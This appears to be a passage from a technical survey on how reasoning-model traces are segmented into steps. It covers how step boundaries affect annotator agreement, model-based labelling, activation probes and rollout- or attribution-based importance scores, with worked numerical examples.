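Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. To get p_e, a researcher multiplies the two annotators' frequencies for each label and adds up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

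Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For unordered labels, D_o is the observed share of disagreements, and D_e is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all annotators' pooled labels differ. Alpha can be computed for any number of annotators, even if they don't all label every item, so it suits ReasoningFlow, where four annotators worked in varying pairs.

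Suppose two annotators, A and B, label the invented trace using three roles. A labels each sentence by what it contributes to its passage, while B labels each sentence by what it does on its own.

| Sentence | (1) | (2) | (3) | (4) | (5) | (6) | (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | Other | Compute | Verify | Verify | Verify | Verify | Other |
| Annotator B | Other | Compute | Verify | Other | Compute | Compute | Other |

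The two annotators agree on four of the seven sentences, so p_o is 0.571. Chance agreement is 4/7 × 1/7 for Verify, 1/7 × 3/7 for Compute and 2/7 × 3/7 for Other, which adds up to 13/49, or 0.265. Kappa is therefore 0.306 / 0.735, or about 0.42. For alpha, the 14 pooled labels are five Verify, four Compute and five Other. The probability that two labels drawn at random from these differ is 0.714, so alpha is 1 − 0.429 / 0.714, or 0.40. Each annotator was perfectly consistent, and the scores are low because of a rule that the guidebook should have settled.

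Li, Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1, given both the guidebook and examples, reached an accuracy of 0.805 and a kappa of 0.764 on a test subset with 30% of the sentences. The label frequencies they publish imply a chance agreement of about 0.173, which is consistent with the reported kappa, since (0.805 − 0.173) / (1 − 0.173) ≈ 0.764. This means GPT-4.1 achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement over chance.

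The same model with the same kind of prompt scored only 0.681 on the full set. If both figures are right, its accuracy on the other 70% of the sentences was about 0.63. A random split of sentences would almost never produce such a large gap. The test subset may have contained easier solutions, or the two experiments may have differed in some other way, so 0.764 may overstate accuracy on the full dataset.

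Kappa also depends on how common each label is. In ThinkARM's gold set, GPT-5's overall kappa was 0.829. GPT-5 matched 86.0% of the labels on reasoning models' responses and 89.3% on non-reasoning models' responses, but its kappa rose less, from 0.825 to 0.854. Non-reasoning models devote more of their text to Implement, which raises chance agreement from about 0.20 to 0.27.

### Agreement on steps that someone has already cut

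Lee and colleagues report the highest agreement between human annotators. The annotators, who were also authors on the paper, discussed their differences afterwards and used them to improve the instructions and examples for the language models. The table compares their agreement with the results of the best model for each task.

| What they labelled | Two people, alpha | Best model and people, alpha | Best model, F1 |
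|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 0.885 | 0.820 (Gemini-3-Flash) | 0.865 |
| Links between steps | 0.919 | 0.677 (Gemini-3.1-Pro) | 0.646 |

Lee and colleagues cite a common rule that an alpha above 0.8 indicates high reliability. Both figures for human annotators are above 0.8, but these annotators had helped design the labels and might agree more than outsiders would.

The alpha of 0.919 for links covers 122,630 pairs of steps, most of which have no link. If about 2% of the pairs were linked, two people who drew links at random at that rate would still agree on about 96% of pairs, so a high percentage of agreement would mean very little. Annotators can reach an alpha that high only if they agree on most of the links themselves.

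These scores don't measure disagreement about boundaries, because both annotators labeled steps that one author had already cut. The researchers also tested the models on these steps. When a model cut the steps itself, 95.6% of the mismatches with the human cuts were cases where one side split a sentence more finely than the other. The model made the finer cut in 64.2% of those cases. Lee and colleagues judged from examples that the overall structure usually stayed compatible, but they don't report an agreement score that combines boundaries and labels.

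*Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to cut programming traces into spans and label each span with one of eight actions. Two people then relabelled a random sample, and their labels agreed with the models' at a kappa of 0.816. This result is also harder to interpret, because the description of the check doesn't specify whether the annotators kept the models' boundaries or drew new ones. Kappa requires both sides to label the same items, so someone would have had to match any new boundaries to the models'.

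Annotators can also disagree because the unit is too large for one label. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, studied traces in which models decide whether one statement follows from another. Two annotators labelled each whole trace as formal, everyday or mixed reasoning. In one example, the premise is that a student may write a thesis or take two extra courses, and the model concludes that the student may write a thesis. One annotator labelled the trace everyday and the other labelled it mixed.

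For traces from reasoning models, the annotators mostly agreed on which signs of formal and everyday reasoning were present, but disagreed on a single label for the whole trace. Labelling smaller pieces might reduce this kind of disagreement. For traces from other models, they disagreed even about the individual signs, which Ozeki and colleagues attribute to vaguer reasoning. Low agreement on whole traces is therefore weak evidence about the reliability of step labels.

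### How model labels change the results

Lee and colleagues also had one person correct the models' labels in 30 of the automatically labelled traces. The models' F1 against the corrected labels was 0.909 for steps and 0.869 for links. The link score is far higher than the 0.646 the models got against labels people made from scratch. Different traces may explain some of the gap, but people who edit existing labels also tend to leave doubtful ones alone. The researchers call the check a test of whether the labels are acceptable, and they expect labels made from scratch to agree less with the models' labels.

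Most of the paper's findings about how errors spread depend on these links, which vary in quality. Gemini-3.1-Pro failed three times in a row on 289 of the 1,260 traces, so Gemini-3-Flash, whose F1 for links was only 0.583, did all the annotation for those traces.

To see whether the choice of annotator mattered, they labelled DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces again with GPT-5.1. Among steps with positive comments from the reasoning model, the share judged correct barely changed, from 78.4% to 78.6%. Among steps with negative comments, it rose from 49.1% to 63.2%. Steps with positive comments were still judged correct more often, but the gap fell from 29 points to 15. A study that relies on a single model's labels may therefore badly misjudge the size of an effect even if it gets the direction right.

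### The roles that annotators confuse

In ReasoningFlow, human annotators disagreed most often about whether a step was Reasoning or something else. For example, one sentence noted that a point was a midpoint and suggested using the midpoint formula. One annotator labelled it Reasoning and the other Planning. Both choices are understandable, because the sentence draws on a fact and announces a method. Such disagreements also led to disagreements about links, since the choice between Reasoning and Planning often decides whether the next link is *infer* or *execute*. The language models made similar errors, often labelling facts, reflections and conclusions as Reasoning.

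For studies of checking, GPT-4.1's most serious labelling error is its overuse of Verify. On the test subset of Li, Zhang and colleagues, its two most common mistakes were labelling Analyze sentences as Verify (4.8% of all sentences) and labelling Implement sentences as Verify (3.2%). The reverse mistakes were rare, at 0.4% and 0.3%. GPT-4.1 labelled 28.4% of the sentences Verify, compared with 20.3% for the human annotators. It found 91% of the sentences the annotators had labelled Verify, but they had given a different label to about a third of the sentences it labelled Verify.

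Calculations inside a check may cause some of these mistakes. Sentences (5) and (6) of the invented trace can both be Implement under the sentence labels, but a model might label (4) through (6) Verify because (4) contains "Let me check". This would be the same disagreement that annotators A and B had.

Labels can thus be 80% accurate and still overestimate verification by 40%. If GPT-5 also overuses the Verify label, the Verify shares in ThinkARM are too high. Comparisons between models would be less affected if GPT-5 overuses the label equally for all of them.

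### Small classifiers and activation probes

Labelling with large models is expensive. Lee and colleagues spent about $2,600 labelling their 1,260 traces and suggest using the labelled traces to train smaller models. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained several small classifiers on 70% of their sentences, or about 2,160. The best was BERT, a much older and smaller language model, with an accuracy of 0.732 and a kappa of 0.671 on the remaining sentences. Classifiers that used embeddings from a Gemini model reached accuracies of 0.587 to 0.704.

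BERT was less accurate than GPT-4.1 but gave a better estimate of how common verification is, so it would be the better choice for someone who only wanted that figure. It labelled 19.4% of the sentences Verify, compared with 18.4% for the annotators, because it missed the label almost as often as it wrongly applied it. It overused Analyze instead. However, the two classifiers may not have been tested on exactly the same sentences, because the share that people labelled Verify differs between the two tests.

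Bogdan and colleagues tried to recognise roles from the model's activations instead of the text. They built their probe in four stages:

1. They ran the traces through the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and recorded the activations at its last layer.
2. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence.
3. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the sentence's role. Rare roles received extra weight.
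4. They divided the traces into five groups and tested the probe on each group in turn, after training it on the other four. Each problem had two traces, so the probe could have seen a tested problem in training.

The probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.71. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the roles' F1 scores, so final answer emission, with about 20 sentences, counts as much as active computation, with about 940. The probe correctly labelled 74% of active computation sentences, 79% of uncertainty management sentences and 85% of final answers. It labelled the other 15% of final answers as result consolidation, the role closest in meaning.

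The result shows that the activations contain information about the roles, but not that the model uses it. The activations also reflect the wording, so the probe could recognise uncertainty management partly by detecting "Wait". A classifier trained only on the text of the same sentences would show how much the activations add. The score of 0.71 can't be compared directly with BERT's scores because the labels, traces and measure all differ.

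### Whether people checked the labels in *Thought Anchors*

GPT-4o assigned the roles that the probe learned to predict, so the probe would also have learned any consistent mistakes in them. Bogdan and colleagues print the full prompt and describe the labelling, but they don't mention any comparison with human labels in that description.

Lee and colleagues are unclear about whether human annotators validated the scheme in *Thought Anchors*. Their table of related work marks it as verified by multiple human annotators, but they write that none of "this work" validates its scheme through agreement between annotators. That statement comes right after a discussion of other papers and may refer only to those, in which case it doesn't contradict the table. They give no agreement figure for *Thought Anchors*.

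GPT-4o was the least accurate of the three models that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested as annotators. It labeled 47.5% of sentences correctly with the basic prompt and 60.9% with the guidebook and examples. These results are only indirect evidence of its accuracy on Bogdan and colleagues' sentences, which could be higher or lower because that study used different categories and gave GPT-4o a one-line definition of each. Having two people label a few hundred of those sentences would give a direct estimate.

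## How the size of a step enters importance scores

An importance score compares a model's behaviour with and without a step, or before and after it, so moving a step's boundary changes what the comparison includes. Two researchers who segment the same trace differently can therefore get different scores, even if they agree on what the model did.

### Three scores based on the model's answers

Bogdan and colleagues define three scores, each comparing two distributions of answers. For forced-answer importance, they interrupt the model just before a step and again just after it, append a phrase that makes it state a final answer immediately, and sample 100 answers at each point. For resampling importance, they let the model continue reasoning from the same two points, 100 times each, and collect its final answers. Counterfactual importance uses the same rollouts but excludes those in which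 the model replaced the step with one of similar meaning.

If F stands for forced answers and R for answers from rollouts, the formulas are:

- forced-answer importance = D(F before ‖ F after)
- resampling importance = D(R before ‖ R after)
- counterfactual importance = D(R before, if the replacement differs in meaning ‖ R after)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over the possible answers *a*,

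D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*a*) ln [P(*a*) / Q(*a*)]

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a model answers correctly in 50% of rollouts before a step and 20% after it. If the only outcomes are right and wrong, the step scores 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8), or 0.223 nats. A rise from 20% to 50% scores 0.193 nats, because the divergence depends on the order of the distributions. The divergence is infinite if an answer occurs before the step and never after it, so an estimate from 100 rollouts needs a rule for zero counts, such as adding a small amount to every count.

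Forced-answer importance tends to be low for plans, because a model that has to answer at once can't carry them out. In sentence 13 of the real 66666 trace, the model proposes to work out the decimal value. Accuracy in the rollouts rises sharply there, but forced-answer accuracy does not. If a single step ran from that proposal to the result in sentence 41, its forced-answer importance would probably be high, because the step would include the calculation as well as the plan.

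### Errors and corrections in the same step

In paragraph 2 of the invented trace, sentence (2) contains the wrong answer and sentence (3) is an objection to it. Suppose rollouts reach the right answer 50% of the time before sentence (2), 20% after it, and 55% after sentence (3).

| Step | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change | KL score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence (2) | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.223 |
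| Sentence (3) | 0.20 | 0.55 | +0.35 | 0.258 |
| Paragraph 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0.005 |

Both sentences have a large effect, but the paragraph seems to have almost none. Its change in accuracy is the sum of the sentences' changes (−0.30 + 0.35 = +0.05), but its KL score is only 0.005 nats, while the sentences' scores total 0.481.

Merging steps can also raise their KL score above the sum of their separate scores. If one sentence raises accuracy from 0.20 to 0.50 and the next raises it to 0.80, their scores are 0.193 and 0.223, which sum to 0.416. Merged into a single step, they score 0.832, exactly twice as much. Therefore, no fixed correction for length can convert sentence scores into paragraph scores.

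Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use the signed change instead. They call it advantage, a term from reinforcement learning for how much better an action turns out than the average alternative:

advantage = success rate after the step − success rate before it

Success can mean a correct answer or, in most of the analyses, the same answer as in the original trace. In one trace, a step suggesting a mistake in the coordinates of a point raised the success rate from about 52% to 94%. An earlier step suggesting a mistake in the problem setup had no effect, although the two steps read similarly.

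The success rate after one step is also the rate before the next, so the advantages in a trace add up to the final rate minus the initial rate. If a model reaches its eventual answer in half of the rollouts from the question and in all of the rollouts from the end of the trace, the total is 0.5, whether the trace has 10 steps or 1,000.

Whether a step passes a fixed threshold therefore depends on its size. Du and colleagues count a step as "consequential" if it changes the success rate by more than 0.1 in either direction. Both sentences in the table would qualify but the paragraph would not, and Du and colleagues would score the paragraph because they split traces at blank lines. When progress is gradual, the reverse can happen. Three steps that each add 0.04 to the success rate would fall short of the threshold separately but pass it as a single step.

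Du and colleagues found that a smaller share of steps was consequential when a model used its thinking mode. Traces with thinking had hundreds of steps, sometimes more than a thousand, while traces without it had dozens to somewhat over a hundred. More steps divide the same total change into smaller parts, so the lower share doesn't show that the thinking mattered less overall.

Sampling noise also limits how small a step researchers can usefully score. Du and colleagues use 50 rollouts at each point, so the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of about 0.1, equal to their threshold. They therefore use an algorithm that divides the sequence of success rates into flat stretches and looks for jumps between them. The algorithm combines evidence from neighbouring steps, so it detects lasting shifts more easily than a drop that the next sentence reverses.

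Noise affects KL scores differently. They can't be negative, so random errors raise the average instead of canceling out. If a step has no effect and there are two possible answers, comparing 100 rollouts with another 100 still gives an average score of about 0.01 nats. That is twice the paragraph's score in the table, and each extra boundary adds a similar amount to the total.

### Steps that repeat each other

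Deleting a step and keeping the rest of the trace causes a different problem. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) removed single steps or replaced them with repetitions of "Let me think...".

The model could still recover the right answer from the remaining steps, so the researchers kept only a chosen set of steps and tested whether that set was enough to reach the answer.

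In the invented trace, sentence (3) implies that the answer is 19, and sentences (4) to (6) derive 19 in another way. Deleting either part leaves the other, so each could score close to zero even if the model would answer 20 with both deleted. A larger step solves this only if it contains both parts. In the real 66666 trace, the repeat of the decimal conversion begins 12 sentences after the original ends, so even a long paragraph would be unlikely to include both.

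### Sums and averages over tokens

Many scores start with a value for each token and combine the values within a step. Suppose five tokens in a 50-token paragraph receive a mean attention of 0.010 from later text, while the other 45 receive 0.001. The paragraph's mean is 0.0019, less than a fifth of the value for the five tokens. The table compares three ways of combining the values, both for this paragraph and for an ordinary 100-token step in which every token receives 0.001.

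| Step | Sum | Mean | Sum divided by the square root of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 tokens | 0.050 | 0.0100 | 0.0224 |
| The other 45 tokens | 0.045 | 0.0010 | 0.0067 |
| The whole paragraph | 0.095 | 0.0019 | 0.0134 |
| The 100-token step | 0.100 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |

Averaging dilutes a short, important passage when the step around it grows. Summing avoids this but tends to give longer steps higher scores, and here it ranks the ordinary 100-token step above the paragraph. Dividing the sum by the square root of the step's length is a compromise that still dilutes the five tokens, but less than averaging does.

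Scores can also favour length even when researchers don't add up token values themselves. Across 13,737 spans in *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026), longer spans tended to have higher importance. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.56, so length accounts for about 31% of the variation in the scores. Longer spans may contain more useful reasoning, or the scoring method may favour length, and a ranking that doesn't control for length can't distinguish between these explanations.

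Attention heads are parallel components of a model that each compute their own attention weights. Bogdan and colleagues look for "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. They average each head's attention between two sentences over every pair of tokens, then identify receiver heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far from the rest. Merging a heavily attended sentence with its neighbours would average its high score with lower ones, so a head might qualify when the steps are sentences but not when they are paragraphs.

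To focus on distant connections, they leave out pairs of sentences fewer than four apart. Their sentences average 29 tokens, so four sentences cover about 117 tokens. Four 16-token chunks would cover only 64, and four segments of an average-length trace split into 20 would cover about 840, a fifth of the trace. The invented trace has 21 pairs of sentences, six of them at least four apart, but it has only three paragraphs, so no two paragraphs are that far apart. Stating the minimum distance in tokens would keep it the same for every segmentation.

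Bogdan and colleagues also block all attention to one sentence and measure how the model's predictions for later tokens change. They average the changes over each later sentence, so a large change in a few tokens can also be diluted when the affected sentence is long. These scores had a mean correlation of 0.20 with scores from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The five-sentence cutoff would cover a different amount of text if the steps were not sentences.

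### Replacements that differ in meaning

When the model resamples a step, it often writes something with the same meaning. Bogdan and colleagues list five alternatives to sentence 13 of the 66666 trace. One, "Let me try converting the number to decimal first...", makes the same proposal as the original sentence and leads to the right answer. Another, "Let me think about the conversion process", leads to a wrong answer.

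Filtering can change the score a lot. Suppose the original sentence proposes the decimal conversion and leads to the right answer 90% of the time. Half of the replacements do the same, while the other half differ and lead to the right answer 30% of the time. Without filtering, accuracy before the step is 60% and the score is 0.311 nats. With only the replacements that differ, accuracy is 30% and the score is 1.033 nats. The unfiltered score is lower in this example, although Bogdan and colleagues suggest that unfiltered scores may overestimate the importance of sentences that the model keeps reproducing.

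An embedding model turns both sentences into vectors, and the cosine similarity of the vectors is used to compare the sentences' meanings. A replacement counts as different if the similarity is below 0.8, the median in the dataset. Because the threshold is the median, about half of all replacements count as different. If the median were recalculated for paragraphs, about half would again count as different, even if nearly all of them made the same argument.

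If the threshold stays at 0.8, longer steps could raise or lower the share of replacements that pass the filter. A longer replacement has more chances to depart from the original, but it may also stay on the same subject and use many of the same terms. Scores become unreliable when few replacements pass, and Bogdan and colleagues give fewer than 10 as an example. If only 10 rollouts remain to compare with 100, chance alone adds about 0.055 nats to a score with two possible answers, compared with 0.01 when all 100 remain.

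The embedding model processes at most 256 tokens. An average sentence fits easily, but a calculation of 14 average-length sentences would have about 400 tokens. If two steps began with the same calculation of this length and differed only in an objection near the end, the model would not process the objection, and the steps would count as having the same meaning.

A related score estimates how much one sentence affects the chance that a similar sentence to a later one appears:

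effect = share of rollouts with a match when the sentence is present − share when a different sentence replaces it

In a problem about page numbers, a plan to count the 4's in the units place raised the chance of a sentence like "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. To find such a sentence, a program searches the whole rollout for the closest match, so shorter steps give it more candidates to compare.

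Removed content can also return later in a rollout. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore keep only rollouts in which nothing similar to the removed sentence appears at any later point, and call the result counterfactual++ importance. For example, a rollout might replace sentence (4) of the invented trace with a pause and propose the decimal check one sentence later. Ordinary counterfactual importance would include it as a rollout without the proposal, while counterfactual++ importance would exclude it. If steps were paragraphs, the pause and the proposal might be in the same step, and the ordinary filter might already detect the match.

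### The cost of more boundaries

An average trace needs about 14,400 rollouts. On average, they start about halfway through the trace and run for roughly 2,100 tokens each, or about 30 million tokens in total. Forced answers need as many samples, but each is only a few tokens long.

Rollouts that start after one step also serve as the rollouts that start before the next, so someone with rollouts from every sentence can compute resampling importance for any longer step made of whole sentences without running the model again. Going from paragraphs to sentences requires new rollouts.

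The compute needed for rollouts can also determine which traces researchers study. Du and colleagues excluded the 19% of thinking-mode traces that had more than 600 steps. At 50 rollouts per step, a 600-step trace already needs 30,000 rollouts. Their thinking-mode results therefore describe the shorter traces, and larger steps would have let them include more.

In a study of how a model screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and sampled only one rollout from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" decisions within each cluster. This gives a usable estimate for a kind of sentence, but not for an individual sentence.

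### Integrated gradients over cue-phrase segments

*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* scores larger units without rollouts. It starts a new segment where a blank line comes before a phrase such as "Wait", "Alternatively", "Going back" or "But just to".

The method uses integrated gradients, which estimate how much each token contributes to the prediction of the correct answer. The calculation starts from an uninformative input, usually the vector of a padding token, and moves towards the real input in 50 small increments. At each increment, it measures how sensitive the prediction is to the token's vector. The token's attribution is the average sensitivity multiplied by the distance moved, summed over the vector's dimensions. A positive attribution means that the token makes the correct answer more likely.

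For a segment of *N* tokens, the researchers compute two quantities:

- attribution strength = Σ |attribution| / √*N*
- direction consistency = |Σ attribution| / Σ |attribution|

Strength is high when tokens have large effects in either direction. Consistency is 1 if all the effects have the same sign and 0 if they cancel out. The researchers select the strongest segments until these account for 70% of the trace's total strength, then drop those with a consistency above 0.8. They regard very consistent segments as shallow, for example because such segments only explain an answer the model has already found.

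Segment boundaries affect both strength and consistency. Suppose the four tokens of an error have attributions of −4, −3, −2 and −1, and the four tokens of its correction have attributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1. As separate segments, the error and the correction each have a strength of 5 and a consistency of 1, so the rule drops both. Merged into one segment, they have a strength of 20/√8, or 7.07, and a consistency of 0, so the rule can keep them. Containing both an error and its correction can therefore make a merged step eligible for selection under this rule, although it lowers the step's importance when researchers measure changes in accuracy.

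About 30% to 40% of segments accounted for 80% of total strength. With the final settings, the researchers selected about 33% of segments, containing 45% of the tokens. They then finetuned models on whole traces but trained them to predict only the selected segments. The table shows average results on six benchmarks when the models always chose the most probable token.

| Model | Accuracy, training on full traces | Accuracy, selected segments | Tokens, training on full traces | Tokens, selected segments |
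|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.8% | 46.9% | 16,520 | 13,506 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.1% | 64.5% | 9,693 | 8,499 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.2% | 45.6% | 10,317 | 9,852 |

The gains in accuracy are less certain than the savings in tokens. The smallest model's average score rose by 2.1 points, but solving four more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 added 2.2 points by itself. Its score on another benchmark, AMC23, fell by 10 points. When the researchers sampled answers at random and averaged over several attempts, the three models gained only 0.8, 0.3 and 1.6 points.

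The researchers also tested other selection methods with the smallest model. Choosing segments at random gave 45.1% accuracy, and choosing 45% of the tokens individually by attribution size gave 46.1%. Choosing strong segments without the consistency rule gave 46.9%, the same as the full method, but the model's responses were about 1,200 tokens longer. Summing attributions without adjusting for length gave similar results to dividing the sum by the square root of the length.

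These experiments test which segments are useful for training, not which ones caused the original answer. Integrated gradients also hold the written trace fixed, so they can capture how an early plan affects the processing of later text, but they don't account for the different text the model might have written without the plan.

### Masking chunks at uncertain points

Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, also works with one finished trace but intervenes on the model's attention. Chang cuts the trace into chunks of 16 tokens, so that differences in length can't explain differences in effect. The method has four stages:

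1. Score each position by the model's uncertainty about the next token and by how much its predictions shift between the five tokens before and the five after.
2. Choose the eight highest-scoring positions that are at least four tokens apart. These are the pivots.
3. At each pivot, block the model's attention to one earlier chunk and record how its predictions change. The text stays the same, and the block applies only at that pivot.
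4. Measure how far each change points in the direction in which predictions moved from the first pivot to the last, then combine the results across pivots. Pivots with higher scores count for more, as do chunks that clearly affect the model's preferred token.

The score is positive if the chunk pushed the predictions in the direction the trace took, and negative if it pushed them away from that direction. The block cuts off only direct access to the chunk, and later tokens may already have carried its information forward.

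Chang tested four models on 24 mathematics problems. The top 5% of chunks accounted for 23% to 28% of the total score, ignoring signs, so influence was concentrated, but most of it came from the other chunks. Predictions changed more when Chang blocked spans that the method associated with the pivots than when Chang blocked random spans of the same length. This difference held for all four models, and for 355 of 500 problems in a larger test of one of the models.

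Distance may explain some of that difference. Chunks next to a pivot's own chunk had two to three times the influence of chunks at least five away. The random spans matched the other spans in length but not in distance. Which chunks count as distant also depends on the unit, since five chunks are only 80 tokens.

In one model's trace for the 66666 problem, a chunk ends with "= 20 bits. But wait,". The chunk includes both the wrong result and the start of the objection, much as a paragraph would, but it cuts the objection off after two words. Earlier in the same trace, two neighbouring chunks that explain how hexadecimal digits correspond to bits scored −1.38 and +2.06. A longer chunk containing both might have scored close to zero, but Chang would have to block them together to find out.

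The number of pivots also affects the ranking of chunks. The median correlation with the original eight-pivot ranking was only 0.34 with four pivots and 0.73 with twelve. Chang acknowledges that fixed chunks and a fixed number of pivots may miss the right level of detail, and suggests chunks of varying size as an extension.

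## Analyses repeated with different step boundaries

Chang varied the number of pivots but kept every chunk at 16 tokens. Few researchers have repeated an analysis with different step boundaries, and those who have mostly looked at effects on label counts, trace exclusions or training results. There is much less evidence about how boundaries affect attribution.

### Label counts

Chen and colleagues split traces into paragraphs at blank lines and allow each paragraph to have more than one of their 17 categories. In the full corpus, 82.2% of paragraphs have one category, about 16% have two and 2% have more. To see whether the choice of unit mattered, they also split 100 randomly chosen traces into sentences.

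| | Paragraphs | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per trace | 111.7 | 182.3 |
| Steps with exactly one category | 73.2% | 89.0% |
| Other steps, per trace | about 30 | about 20 |

The last row follows from the first two. Splitting by sentence removes only about a third of the mixed steps, so many sentences also do more than one job. The percentage improves more than the count because splitting by sentence produces 63% more steps. The 100 traces had a lower share of single-category paragraphs than the full corpus (73.2% compared with 82.2%), so they may not be typical.

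The share of deductive reasoning changed the most, rising by 6.15%. The share of information organisation, which includes reviewing and restating earlier results, fell by 3.34%. Chen and colleagues expected the rise in deductive reasoning, because a long derivation counts as one step when traces are split into paragraphs but as several when they are split into sentences. Measuring shares in tokens would reduce this effect.

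Chen and colleagues describe the two distributions as broadly consistent, but their main findings compare correct traces with incorrect ones. They find, for example, that the share of information organisation is just over four percentage points lower in incorrect traces. Changing the boundaries moved the overall share by almost as much. The change wouldn't matter if it affected correct and incorrect traces equally, but they don't report the comparison for sentences. A sample of 100 traces could hardly settle the question. Only about 8% of the automatically labelled traces are incorrect, so a random sample would contain around eight of them.

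### Excluded traces

A segmentation rule can also determine which traces a study includes. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier finding that answers are more reliable when a model's uncertainty falls at every step. At each step boundary, the model continues the partial trace five times, and a program computes the entropy of the resulting answers. A trace is "monotone" if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

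Cochran registered the analysis plan before running four models on the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH-500. The plan was to cut traces at blank lines, allow at most eight steps, and exclude any trace in which fewer than two steps yielded a readable answer. The table shows the results for GSM8K.

| Model | Excluded traces | Median entropy values per trace | Monotone traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 14.0% | 3 | 69.3% |
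| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7% | 5 | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 5 | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.0% | 8 | 1.3% |

The exclusions happened mainly because the prompt told the models to put each step on its own line, but the rule required a blank line between steps. Mistral often followed the prompt literally, so the program treated its whole solution as one step. When Cochran reran 100 of the Mistral problems and kept the text, the blank-line rule excluded 14 traces. Splitting at every line break would have given all 14 at least two steps.

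The blank-line rule also produced fewer steps in traces that it didn't exclude. In the reruns, Mistral's median was 2 steps when splitting at blank lines and 8 when splitting at line breaks. For Qwen on MATH-500, the medians were 7 and 25.

A trace with fewer steps is more likely to count as monotone. If entropy had a 10% chance of rising at each step, independently of the others, a trace with three values would be monotone 81% of the time and a trace with eight values 48% of the time. Mistral's high share of monotone traces therefore doesn't show that its uncertainty falls more steadily than Qwen's.

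The link between monotone traces and correct answers seems less sensitive to step boundaries. In the original study, where traces were cut mainly at markers such as "Step 1:", Qwen's monotone traces on GSM8K were correct 11.5 percentage points more often than its other traces. Cochran found a difference of 9.6 points. However, the two studies also differed in other ways, including the sampling temperature. Cochran had planned to repeat the analysis with line breaks, sentences and 40-token windows, but did not.

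Three of the four models are ordinary language models prompted to work step by step. The fourth, a reasoning model, lost no traces, but many of its traces reached the eight-step limit, so their last step contains all the remaining text.

### Training results

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares kinds of step boundary by training a model with each. The boundaries divide each trace into slices, and a second model classifies each slice as sound or unsound. The reasoning model's reward combines a point for a correct answer with the share of its slices classified as sound.

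Their usual rule cuts at line breaks and at words such as "Wait" or "Therefore". It then joins neighbouring pieces until a new idea clearly begins or the slice reaches 320 tokens, about 11 average-length sentences in Bogdan and colleagues' traces. The table compares this rule with two alternatives and with ordinary training, which rewards only the final answer.

| Training method | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Training time |
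|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 56.3% | 16 hours |
| Fixed-length windows | 58.7% | 19 hours |
| Line breaks and cue words, with a length limit | 61.3% | 19 hours |
| Slices chosen by a language model | 61.6% | 35 hours |

Fixed windows gave about half the improvement of the usual rule. Compared with the usual rule, letting a language model choose the slices nearly doubled training time and raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. With 30 problems, 0.3 points is less than a tenth of a problem per attempt, so the two methods are practically equal in accuracy. The 2.6-point advantage over fixed windows is also less than one problem.

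Slice length mattered more than the type of rule. Liu, Ye and colleagues tried eight lengths with the following results:

| Slice length in tokens | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| 160 | 57.4% |
| 320 | 61.3% |
| 480 | 61.5% |
| 560 | 61.4% |
| 800 | 61.0% |
| 960 | 59.3% |
| 1,120 | 56.5% |
| 1,440 | 56.8% |

They suggest that short slices often contain no explicit error and that very long ones nearly always contain one. Either way, the judging model sees mostly one verdict and learns little. Length also changes the reward directly. One unsound slice out of ten lowers the share of sound slices to 0.9, but if the slices are twice as long, there are only five, and the same error lowers the share to 0.8. The researchers don't report how long the fixed windows were, so length may partly explain why those windows did worse.

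In these results, the most useful slices for training are far longer than a sentence. The results can't show how boundaries affect the analysis of a particular trace, because each training run produces a different model that writes different traces.

### Choosing between finished traces

Gwak and colleagues came closer to changing only the boundaries. They average the entropy of the model's next-token predictions over each step and scale the averages from 0 to 1 within each trace. They then compute two scores, the number of unusually large jumps between neighbouring steps and the variance across all steps. For each problem, they sample five traces and compare the accuracy of the traces with the highest and lowest scores.

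They report that traces with few jumps and high variance are more often correct. They first found this by splitting traces at blank lines, then repeated the analysis with 2,048-token windows and with cuts at words such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively". The table counts how often each pattern appears in their published results for three models on three mathematics competitions.

| Boundaries | Fewer jumps, higher accuracy | Higher variance, higher accuracy |
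|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9, with 3 reversals |
| 2,048-token windows | 0 of 9, with 9 ties | 8 of 9, with 1 reversal |
| Cue words | 7 of 9, with 2 reversals | 4 of 9, with 2 ties and 3 reversals |

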